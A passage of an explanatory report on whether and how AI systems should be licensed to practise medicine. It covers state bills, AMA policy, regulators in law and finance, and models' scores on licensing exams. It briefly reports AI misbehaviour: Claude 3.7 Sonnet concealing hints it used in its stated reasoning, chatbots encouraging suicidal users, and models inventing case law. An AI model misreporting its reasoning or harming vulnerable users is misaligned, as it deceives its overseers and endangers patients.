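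Utah's Doctronic pilot is moving more slowly than the Act would allow. In early November, according to Tanner, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. When the state's medical licensing board asked for a suspension in April, it argued that a renewal requires a clinical reassessment and is not a clerical task. Under the Act, the test would instead be whether patients do as well with the AI as with clinicians, and the company would choose the method.

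A full license in one state would also help the company expand into others. Another state with a similar law would have to license the company without a new provisional period. This would not apply if that state found the first state's rules materially less protective, if it found that the company was not in good standing, or if the company wanted to do more than its first license allowed. Companies would have a reason to apply first in whichever state would approve them fastest.

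### Law firms and investment advisers

Regulators outside medicine already license companies whose software does professional work. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its legal services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its software writes to the debtor and prepares the documents for a claim if the debtor does not pay.

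The SRA said it had looked at how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. As with any other firm, named solicitors are accountable for Garfield's standards and the firm must carry insurance. In checking the software, the SRA focused on hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, because models are prone to inventing court decisions, and it needs the client's approval for every step. The SRA did not announce an exam score or error rate for the model.

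Barring the software from citing cases was a sensible substitute for testing it, because a firm can write debt letters without them. A blood pressure service can't be restricted in the same way, because its whole job is deciding whether to renew the drug. Garfield's client can also read a letter and see that the sum is wrong, whereas few patients could tell that a dose is wrong for their kidneys. Finally, the SRA's arrangement includes solicitors who can lose their own right to practice, while under Cicero's Act the company holds the only license that covers the AI's decisions.

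American financial regulation leaves even more of the responsibility for the software to the firm. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, firms paid to give investment advice must generally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. This requirement covers robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront, which ask customers about their goals and risk tolerance and use an algorithm to choose and adjust their investments.

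An adviser applying to the SEC describes its owners, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. The SEC has 45 days to register the firm or start proceedings to refuse it. The SEC does not test the firm's algorithm. A firm that advertises itself as registered must warn clients that registration does not imply any particular level of skill or training. Most states require a human who gives investment advice for such a firm to pass an exam or hold an equivalent qualification.

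Robo-advisers still have duties concerning their software. In guidance published in 2017, SEC staff told them to explain to clients how the algorithm works, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and adopt procedures for testing and monitoring their code. The firms test the code themselves, and the SEC can inspect their records afterward.

The SEC's case against Betterment shows how this works. The firm offered a service that sold losing investments to reduce clients' taxes. The SEC said that between 2016 and 2019, Betterment failed to tell clients that its software had begun checking some accounts less often, and that coding errors stopped the service from working for others. Together, more than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in possible tax benefits. In 2023, Betterment agreed to pay $9 million without admitting or denying the findings.

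The penalty was larger than the loss, and clients could get their money back. This case is the best evidence here for licensing companies, because the SEC could punish the firm without having examined the algorithm in advance. But enforcement took years, and a payment in 2023 can make up for a tax benefit lost in 2016 but not for a stroke. Relying on penalties after the fact is therefore riskier in medicine, so the state's checks before a service opens matter more there.

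### Objections to the Act

The automatic license is the weakest part of the Act as a safeguard. The Act's sponsors want to prevent what they call "bureaucratic pocket vetoes", in which an agency stops a service by never deciding. They argue that delay also harms patients because doctors are in short supply.

The United States did something similar with drugs from 1938 to 1962. A company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object to its application within a fixed period, initially 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each drug before sale.

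Kelsey would have had less power to withhold approval under Cicero's Act. A director who failed to request information in the first 30 days could not later deny the license just because that information had been missing, as long as the company supplied it within ten days of being asked. Cicero's automatic license expires after 90 days, unlike the old drug approvals. But a state could pressure a slow agency in safer ways, for instance by refunding the fee or letting the company ask a court to order a decision.

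The sponsors also argue that the alternative to licensed AI is unlicensed AI. Consumer apps already give medical advice with no oversight or malpractice insurance, and the Act would bring AI care "inside the regulatory tent", in the Cicero Institute's words. This argument is weakened by the table of levels, which exempts an app that advises patients directly about a chronic condition as long as the patient decides what to do. A chatbot could therefore recommend a blood pressure drug without a license. Some exempt companies might volunteer for L0 to bill insurers, but those with the most to hide would have little reason to volunteer.

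Nonalgorithmic mainly objects that the medical director, the only physician in the arrangement, "is shielded from" the software's decisions. Under the Act, serving as medical director does not by itself make a physician professionally liable for what the AI does. A patient might still be able to sue a director who ignored repeated reports of dangerous renewals, since that would be the director's own negligence. Protecting physicians from automatic liability is reasonable if they cannot check thousands of decisions a day, but it leaves the patient dependent on the company's ability to pay.

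That ability could be limited. One physician often has three million dollars of annual coverage. If a service with 100,000 patients had the same amount, a single flaw that harmed a few dozen could exhaust it. The Act tells companies to take the scale of their service into account but does not say how, and a start-up might have few assets beyond its insurance.

Another way to make companies answerable is malpractice liability, which Utah is considering. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on November 24, 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, anyone who controls an AI system that acts before a clinician reviews its decision would count as a health care provider for malpractice purposes. This would include the developer and anyone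 with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them.

The woman with high potassium could then sue the company that ran the service, or the larger company that built it if the first ran out of money. Such services could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Under the draft, a clinician who checks only a sample of the AI's decisions, or who has too many to judge each one properly, would not count as reviewing them.

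Utah's approach offers patients more protection than Cicero's, but it could apply more widely than its drafters intend. Nonalgorithmic points out that a hospital that configures an AI system might count as controlling it. A small hospital liable for the full cost of a developer's mistake might decide not to use the system.

### Professional and commercial interests

Cicero presents the two-thirds rule as protection against physicians who would use regulation to keep out competitors, a concern that has some basis. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, was not immune from antitrust law. The board had told people who weren't dentists to stop offering teeth whitening.

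Cicero's own board would be hard for physicians to capture, however. Clinicians of all kinds would hold only four of the nine seats, so they could not pass a restriction by themselves even with a simple majority rule, and the governor could remove any member at any time. The two-thirds requirement would mainly let the four expert members block a restriction that every clinician and the public member supported.

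Nonalgorithmic notes that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute, and argues that the cap on damages, the two-thirds rule and the insurance provisions serve AI companies. Under the insurance provisions, insurers could not refuse to cover a medically necessary service solely because a licensed AI provided it. In an earlier pitch, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, the institute openly promoted the benefits to business, promising legal certainty for investors and a way for start-ups to avoid waiting years for federal device clearance.

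Free-market conservatives have attacked the same bill from the other side. In *House Bill 945*, written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) gave Idaho's version a score of minus six. Miller objected to the new board, the fees, insurance, bond and licensing requirements, and the fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Established companies can absorb those costs more easily than new ones, so the license could protect the first AI companies to get it.

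Idaho legislators introduced that bill on March 25, 2026. Two days later, Tim Frost of Cicero Action, the institute's advocacy affiliate, presented it to the Idaho House Business Committee, whose members asked about human oversight and hacking, according to the committee's *Minutes* (2026). The committee voted to hold the bill, and it did not advance.

Iowa House lawmakers advanced a similar bill the same week. The only speaker in favor, a Cicero lobbyist, argued that autonomous AI could help underserved areas, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group, wanted a trained person to remain as "a safety check". Iowa's bill did not pass either.

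Some physicians want to rule out such licenses. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution submitted to a section of the American Medical Association in March, Tyroch (2026) asked the association to draft a law prohibiting the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licensure of AI "providers". Such a law would not stop Cicero's Act, which gives the licensing power to a different state office.

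The proposal may reach more states through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of state legislators and businesses that distributes model bills. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* is nearly identical to version 2.0, with the same nine-member board and two-thirds vote. ALEC posted it as a draft from one of its legislative members. Drafts become official ALEC policy only if legislators on its board of directors approve them after a task force vote.

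AI health companies are asking federal officials for a single national license, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*.

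## The case for keeping professional licenses for people

Many physicians oppose licensing either a model or a company to practice medicine. In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA also objects to calling the software "doctor" and distinguishes tools that support health care from the practice of medicine.

The best argument for this position rests on the obligations that come with a license. A physician owes her patients duties that they can enforce in court. If something goes wrong, she has to explain her reasons to the medical board, which can discipline her. Software has no legal duties, because in law it is neither a person nor a company. It can produce an explanation, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached its decision, and the software loses nothing if a board revokes its license.

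A license also gives a physician some independence from her employer. If a hospital tells her to discharge patients too early, she has good reason to refuse, because the medical board could revoke her license, which would be worse than losing her job. More than three-quarters of American physicians now work for hospitals or other companies, so this protection matters more than it did when most physicians owned their practices. A company that wanted its AI system to discharge patients earlier could probably change the system's instructions.

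### The American Medical Association's policies

At the American Medical Association's (AMA) annual meeting in June 2026, its policymaking delegates adopted the principle that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions by itself. Much of what they adopted concerns health insurers, which use software to help decide whether to pay for treatment. The AMA wants physicians with relevant expertise to review those decisions, and it wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind each denial. It will also press for audits every year and whenever a model, its training data or the guidelines change significantly.

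The case for a human reviewer is easiest to make in insurance. An insurer saves money when its software wrongly denies a claim, while a physician has a professional duty that conflicts with that incentive. But a physician's signature guarantees little if she doesn't have time to read the file. ProPublica reported in 2023 that physicians at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

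In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents that allows more independence than the June principle suggests. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, agents may perform clinical functions if evidence supports them and their performance stays high. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

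The AMA does use the word "licensure" in this framework, but it means authorization for a defined clinical capacity, not a license to practice medicine. For example, an AI agent authorized to adjust insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes could not treat the same patients' asthma, even if it could do so well, whereas a physician's license would let her treat both.

This is closer to Bergman's proposal than it seems from the November policy. The AI in his rural clinic would also receive a list of permitted tasks after a period of supervision. The larger disagreement is over whether an AI should ever handle a whole visit alone. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that "physicians have to be in the loop".

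Whyte also argued that performing a diagnostic test is not by itself the practice of medicine, which he called an art. This argument could weaken his side's legal position. State laws generally define the practice of medicine to include diagnosing, treating and prescribing, so people need a license to do them. If diagnosis didn't count as practicing medicine, a company could argue that its software needs no license for it.

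The AMA has also published a liability framework that assigns responsibility according to who had authority over the AI's decision, who had the relevant information and who could have prevented the harm. In the earlier example, an AI service renewed a patient's lisinopril despite a dangerous potassium result. If the company never connected the service to the lab's records, the company would be responsible, and a supervising physician who saw only a list of renewals would not. If the physician had the potassium result on her screen and approved the renewal anyway, she would share the responsibility.

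This is fairer to clinicians than Bressman's scale, but it may be harder on patients. The woman with high potassium would have to find out who knew what before she could tell whom to sue, and most of the records would belong to the company.

### State boards and therapy chatbots

The Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 guidance treats AI as a tool whose user is responsible for the result. Under the guidance, physicians should be able to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's suggestion. The Federation set up a workgroup on AI in 2026. The workgroup's conclusions could influence rules in many states, because boards often base their own rules on the Federation's model policies.

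Some states have already reserved mental health care for people. In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and, with the client's written consent, notes on recorded sessions, but not to talk with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. Nevada passed a law the same year that prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to do the work of a mental health professional.

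Both laws are easier to enforce against a product sold as therapy than against a general chatbot. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials, peer support and religious counseling. Someone who tells ChatGPT about her divorce is probably not receiving therapy as the law defines it, even if she would have much the same conversation with a therapist. So the laws most reliably stop companies that openly built a product for mental health.

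A ban also stops products that work. Researchers at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and reported in 2025 that symptoms of depression fell by about half among users with depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial can't show that Therabot matches a human therapist, and staff watched the conversations so they could step in if needed. But many people who might use such a product would otherwise have no therapist.

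The bans make the most sense as a temporary measure. Legislators had heard of chatbots encouraging suicidal users, and no agency was checking the products. If a state could identify the safe ones, a ban on all of them would be hard to defend.

### Device clearance and its limits

For AI that performs a single task, supporters of human licenses can point to the FDA's existing rules. In 2018 the agency authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and indicates whether a primary care office should refer the patient to a specialist. No physician reads the photographs. The company enrolled 900 patients in a trial at ten primary care sites and set its targets in advance. The software caught about 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of those without it.

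IDx-DR makes a medical decision on its own, without a license, and its maker carries malpractice insurance for it. The arrangement works because the task is narrow. Every patient gets the same kind of photograph, the software chooses between two answers, and expert readers can establish which one is right. Europe has a similar product, ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays it finds normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a journal article arguing against autonomous AI doctors, puts ChestLink's sensitivity at 99.9 percent.

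A general model has none of these advantages. Many questions people ask it have no single right answer, and a trial of one use proves little about the others. Testing only ten thousand of the possible uses, with 900 patients each, would take nine million patients. Most devices reach the market by a shorter route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That route doesn't help much when no earlier product resembles the new one. The FDA also limits how far a company may change a cleared product without going back to the agency.

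Nor does clearance alone let software write a prescription, since state law decides who may do that.

The AMA has asked the FDA to oversee generative AI more closely as the risk increases. The agency may go further and borrow from the licensing proposals. According to Axios, the FDA's August discussion paper raised the idea of assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. Under that approach, the FDA could require something like an exam and a supervised period without licensing the software.

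### Authorizing one function at a time

The AMA's October framework would accommodate some systems that do more than a narrow device but less than a general practitioner. A hospital could use one model for several functions, each authorized on its own evidence. If the model proved bad at adjusting insulin, the hospital could stop using it for that and still use it to summarize charts.

Authorizing an AI agent for a single function is difficult because patients don't bring their problems one function at a time. A woman who comes about her insulin may mention that her chest felt tight on the stairs. An agent authorized only for insulin should hand her to a clinician, but recognizing the symptom is a diagnostic skill outside its authorization. Whoever authorizes an agent for one function would therefore need to test how well it notices problems outside that function.

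Functions that work separately may also fail together. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which researchers built AI systems from several agents and tested them on 2,400 real hospital cases of abdominal illness. A system that combined the best-scoring agents for each step reached the right diagnosis in 68 percent of cases, while a system with weaker agents reached it in 77 percent. A regulator who assessed each agent separately would have preferred the worse system. The study covered diagnosis in one group of illnesses, but the problem could arise wherever one agent depends on another's output.

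Authorizing a model one function at a time is still the most practical of this camp's alternatives. It produces evidence about the task patients will encounter, and a bad result stops only that use. But for a model that clinicians consult about everything, the list of functions would soon grow too long to be useful.

### Private certification

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman distinguished licensing from certification, under which people without a certificate may still do the work. He thought certification could give customers nearly all the benefit of licensing without letting a profession restrict entry, and he opposed licensing even for physicians. He was writing about government certificates, but private ones work the same way.

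Health care already relies heavily on private certificates. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025 and planned a voluntary certification based on it. A hospital that buys software can make good use of such a certificate because it has staff who can read the report behind it. But a patient choosing an app would probably treat any official-looking badge as a guarantee.

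Certification can also have legal effect without becoming a license. In 2025 the California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the attorney general would approve private organizations to certify AI models and applications. A developer could use its certificate as a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed the bill, calls such certifiers independent verification organizations. The bill did not become law that year.

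The bill departs most from professional practice in its legal defense. Neither a medical license nor specialty board certification protects a physician from a malpractice suit. Under SB 813 as introduced, an injured person could lose her case because a private organization had approved the product. That organization would depend on developers for its income, and developers could look for a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to mortgage securities for the banks that paid them.

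A revocable certificate would reduce the problem somewhat. If the certifier kept checking the product and withdrew the certificate when performance fell, the developer would lose its defense against later claims. But uncertified products would remain legal, and companies could keep selling them to anyone who didn't ask for a certificate. Hospitals and malpractice insurers could limit those sales by refusing to deal with uncertified products. The certificate would then work much like a license in hospitals, except that no public authority would have set its requirements.

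### Does a license need a person?

The argument from duties rules out a license held by a model alone, but not one held by a company. A company lacks a personal duty to the patient that can override its interest in profit, and Cicero's proposed duty of loyalty is meant to create one by statute. It's unclear how well that would work, because a regulator would have to discover disloyalty from outside the company, while a physician employed there sees it happening.

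People's ability to explain their decisions is a weaker reason to reserve licenses for them than it seems. Models do give unreliable accounts of their reasoning. When Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. But psychologists have shown for decades that people also misreport why they made a choice. A board investigating the lisinopril case would mostly want to know whether the potassium result was available, and whether the system or physician took it into account. Good software logs could show whether the result was available with more certainty than a physician's memory, but it would still be difficult to determine whether either the system or the physician took it into account.

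Discipline protects patients in two ways, by removing practitioners who do harm and by giving the others a reason to be careful. Removal works at least as well on software, since a state can stop every copy at once. But the incentive to be careful has to act on a person or a company.

Together, the three arguments show that someone who can be sued and punished must be responsible for every AI decision. It doesn't follow that a physician must review each one, because that is a claim about safety and needs evidence that the review helps.

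### Whether a physician in the loop makes care safer

Emanuel and his co-authors contend in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that autonomous AI will soon provide better care than physicians who use AI. They also warn that physicians' skills may decline as they depend more on AI. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030, and that physical procedures will still keep clinicians involved.

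As an AI improves, its reviewer has to be more accurate to avoid making the results worse. Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision in 100 of every 1,000 cases and a physician catches half of its errors. She fixes 50 cases, so she does more good than harm as long as she wrongly overrules fewer than 50 of the 900 correct decisions, or one in 18. Now suppose the AI improves and makes only 20 errors. If she still catches half, she fixes 10 cases, so she does more good than harm only if she wrongly overrules fewer than 10 of the 980 correct decisions, or one in 98.

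Some errors are more serious than others, so a physician who intervened only when a decision looked dangerous might overrule the AI very rarely and still prevent most of the deaths its errors would cause. The main dispute is whether reviewers can work this way, and few studies have tested it.

The evidence on teams of people and AI is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024, most of them outside medicine, and found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance where people had been better than the AI and hurt it where the AI had been better. McDuff and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025 for difficult published cases. The AI alone included the right diagnosis in its ten best guesses 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for physicians using the AI and 44 percent for physicians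 using ordinary references.

In another 2025 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases that asked what to do next for a patient. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent, about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7), while physicians without it scored 35.7. Both trials used older models than those now available, which favors Emanuel, but they also used written cases that somebody had already tidied up, which does not favor him. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, accepts that AI alone can beat people using AI on complex reasoning, but notes that such studies leave out much of clinical practice.

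Human review has also worked on real patients. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader and to mark suspicious areas. They found 29 percent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without AI, with 44 percent less reading. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't settle the dispute. It does show that people can do better with AI than without it when the work is divided carefully.

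Some evidence supports the worry that professionals lose skills when they use AI. After four Polish centers introduced AI for colonoscopy, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which their doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28 to 22 percent. The study was observational, and other changes may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it counts both against and for mandatory human review. Reviewers who have lost their skills will miss more errors, but patients will also have nobody to fall back on if the AI fails.

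Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a different objection in a reply to the *JAMA* article. Ranji draws on medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes. Emanuel's five tasks are all processes, and better processes don't always produce better outcomes. For example, Medicare once graded hospitals on whether patients with pneumonia got antibiotics within four hours. Some hospitals responded by giving antibiotics to people who turned out not to have pneumonia, and Medicare later relaxed the rule.

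Other physicians reacted angrily. The oncologist Vinay Prasad called the online response "fierce" but found the central claim entirely possible. Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. This is a poor test of the claim because the *JAMA* article concerns cognitive tasks, and a patient with chest pain needs people to draw blood and open arteries.

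The evidence supports human review for now, at least where mistakes are dangerous and nobody has measured the AI on real patients, but it doesn't support a permanent rule. A law that required a physician to approve every decision would stay in force even if trials showed that this approval did harm. In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), Emanuel argued that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it.

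### Whether the profession is protecting its income

Friedman regarded the AMA as, in effect, a trade union that kept physicians' pay high by limiting their numbers. Later research supports part of this view. Kleiner and Krueger found in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers without a license, while government certification had a much smaller effect. Some of that premium may reflect skill, but it gives licensed professionals a reason to prefer licenses to certificates.

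Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* describes a "sweeping policy" from the AMA's June meeting that supports physician ownership of practices and opposes arrangements that could give unlicensed companies control of them. The policy can be read both as protecting patients from managers who put profit first and as protecting physicians from competitors with more money.

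The older dispute over nurse practitioners shows that physicians' motives are a poor guide to whether they are right. Physicians have long argued that nurse practitioners need their supervision. In 2016 Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter state rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of a child's checkup by 3 to 16 percent and did not seem to make care safer. But Chan and Chen, studying emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, found that patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed longer and had more preventable hospitalizations than those treated by physicians. Physicians had a financial interest in both settings, but the evidence supported them only in the emergency departments.

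The AMA has not opposed every AI that replaces a physician's work. Since 2019 its policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for the AI's failures and insure against them. In 2021 the panel that maintains the AMA's billing codes added a code for retinal tests like IDx-DR, which lets clinics bill for a diagnosis that no physician made.

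## What passing a licensing exam shows about a model

Both detailed proposals for licensing a model begin with an exam. Bergman and colleagues would require the AI to match the median test-taker on the USMLE, while Bressman and colleagues want new tests written for machines. Either exam would be useful only if models that score well also treat patients well. Researchers have good evidence of that link in physicians, but the reasons it holds for them may not apply to a model.

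### Why exams work for people

*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) compared the scores of 2,525 physicians who had trained outside the United States with the results of 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. Each additional point on the USMLE's clinical knowledge exam was associated with a 0.2 percent lower death rate in the hospital, after adjustment for how sick the patients were and for differences among physicians and hospitals. A score one standard deviation higher (about 20 points, roughly the typical distance between a candidate's score and the average) was associated with a death rate about 4 percent lower.

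A later analysis, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), combined the scores from all three parts of the exam. It covered 150,907 patients with five common conditions, of whom 2.7 percent died in the hospital. Patients whose physicians had scored one standard deviation higher had 6 percent lower odds of dying, or about one fewer death for every 600 patients. The research came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam and benefits from evidence that it works.

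The pattern also appears with a different exam. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, physicians who care for hospital inpatients. Patients of those in the top quarter on the specialty board exam were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter. The ratings that supervisors had given the same physicians at the end of residency predicted none of the outcomes studied, which gives some reason to doubt that supervised practice will catch what an exam misses.

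Exams can also test how physicians talk with and examine patients. Canadian researchers followed 3,424 physicians who had taken a national exam of these clinical skills between 1993 and 1996. About 17 percent later had at least one complaint that regulators investigated and retained, mostly about communication or quality of care. Physicians who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38 percent more of these complaints, and the communication score provided information that the written exam did not. The USMLE dropped its own clinical skills exam in 2021, so passing all three parts today would not show that an AI can talk to a patient.

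*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found that British doctors who did badly on postgraduate exams were more likely to face professional sanctions later. Discussing the Pennsylvania research, the paper notes that nobody can randomly assign physicians to high and low scores, so it is hard to prove that what the exam measures is what saves patients. High scorers may also get jobs at better hospitals, and the statistical adjustments may not fully remove that advantage. In Abulela's data, differences between hospitals explained 12 percent of the variation in deaths, and differences between physicians explained only 5 percent.

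Some studies have found no link between exam scores and other measures of performance. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* includes a 2021 study in which USMLE scores did not predict supervisors' ratings of first-year residents. In a small 2005 study, the scores did not predict how well residents handled encounters with people trained to act as patients.

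A licensing exam tests only a sample of medicine, and a physician's training covers much of the rest. A physician who knows that lisinopril can raise potassium has almost certainly learned to look for a recent potassium result before renewing the prescription. A model may state that fact just as reliably without ever checking for the result.

The studies compared physicians with other physicians, nearly all of whom had similar training. In that group, a high score is probably a sign of diligence and careful reading as well as knowledge, and those habits carry over to the ward. A model can get the same score by learning from an enormous amount of text without forming those habits, so its score is not evidence of them. If the Pennsylvania results applied to models, the best models would already lose fewer patients than almost any physician. That may be true, but researchers would have to measure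 patient outcomes to find out.

### From GPT-4 to nearly perfect scores

Within a few years, language models went from barely passing professional exams to beating most candidates. In 2022 OpenAI's Codex answered 60.2 percent of the questions in MedQA, a public collection of USMLE-style questions on which 60 percent counts as passing. GPT-4 reached 86.1 percent the next year. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models in September 2026. The top two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each scored 94.7 percent, compared with about 87 percent for human experts.

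The best-known legal result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the test most states use to license lawyers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave GPT-4's combined score as 297, well above the 273 required in Arizona, which was a high threshold compared with other states.

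Eulerich and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 averaged 53 percent on exams for four accounting qualifications, including certified public accountant, and that GPT-4 averaged 85 percent once they gave it worked examples and let it use tools. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues gave models mock versions of the three Chartered Financial Analyst exams, which lead to a private certification, not a license. Six models passed all three, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.6 percent on the first.

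The most convincing medical result comes from Spain's MIR, the national exam in which medical graduates compete for residency places. The health ministry released the January 2026 questions only after candidates had sat the exam. Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) ran the models two days later and reported the results in *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*. GPT-5.2 answered 199 of 200 questions correctly. Instructors who prepare candidates for the exam got 194, and candidates who had shared their answer sheets averaged 131. A company that sells exam preparation paid for the research, but its own chatbot scored lower than the leading models, with 171.

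Scores on other medical exams vary more. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on two years of Japan's national medical exam. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination*, GPT-5 scored 79.2 percent on a specialist exam, compared with 72.5 percent for physicians, a difference that could be due to chance.

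Models do worst in fields where they had little training text. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exams that people must pass to run a nuclear reactor in the United States. An open model with 31 billion parameters, small enough to run on one workstation, scored 51.94 percent before any additional training, and the pass mark is 80 percent. Medical and legal writing is plentiful on the internet, but most knowledge about running reactors is in regulatory and manufacturers' documents that are harder to find. The model was much weaker than the ones that scored very high on the MIR, so size explains part of the gap. Still, a high score in medicine is no reason to expect one in every licensed job.

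### What the human median still separates

Every leading model that Carpio Salmerón and colleagues tested beat the average candidate by a wide margin. A licensing office that required an AI to match the human median on that exam would reject none of them and could not tell which was safest.

The requirement would still weed out some smaller models. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies. All six larger models beat the human experts' 87 percent on MedQA, but only two of the smaller ones did. The smaller models' scores ranged from 67.5 to 94.0 percent. Hospitals have good reason to want small models, which they can run on their own computers to keep patients' records in the building. Two models of about the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 67.5 and 91.9 percent, so a rural clinic that picked the wrong one would be much worse off,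 even though both would pass at 60 percent.

Similar exam scores can hide large differences between stronger models. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on questions from the Spanish residency exam. GPT-6 Sol got almost all of them right, and GPT-6 Luna scored within two points of it. But on diagnosing written cases, Luna scored about 13 points lower than Sol. A licensing office that saw only the exam scores would have judged them equally good.

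The median also depends on whose scores go into it, as the argument over GPT-4's bar exam result shows. OpenAI put the score at about the 90th percentile, meaning that GPT-4 did better than 90 percent of test-takers. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, however. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could match the figure only to an Illinois chart for February 2019. Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Using July results and national data on first-time candidates, Martínez got these estimates:

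| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam but questioned how the original graders marked its essays, which count for half of the total. Martínez also gives two values, 45th and 48th, for one of GPT-4's percentile rankings.

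GPT-4 scored above the median of people who took the exam and slightly below the median of people who passed it. Bergman's threshold uses recent test-takers, some of whom fail. An office that wanted an AI to be as good as a typical licensed physician should exclude the ones who fail. Doing so makes little difference for the strongest models on multiple-choice exams, but it could matter for small models and for any exam with written answers.

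### Changing the questions

Most exam questions include the right answer among four or five options, whereas a doctor seeing a patient with a cough has to come up with the possible diagnoses. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from 2,576 questions, had the models write their own answers, and used another model to grade them. A human expert who checked 50 of the grades agreed with 49.

Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent when the answer options were removed. Even GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model without options, dropped from about 90 percent to about 66. The two versions of MedGemma, Google's models for medicine, had the largest losses, at 40 and 38 points, which suggests that specialized training had partly taught them to rely on the answer options.

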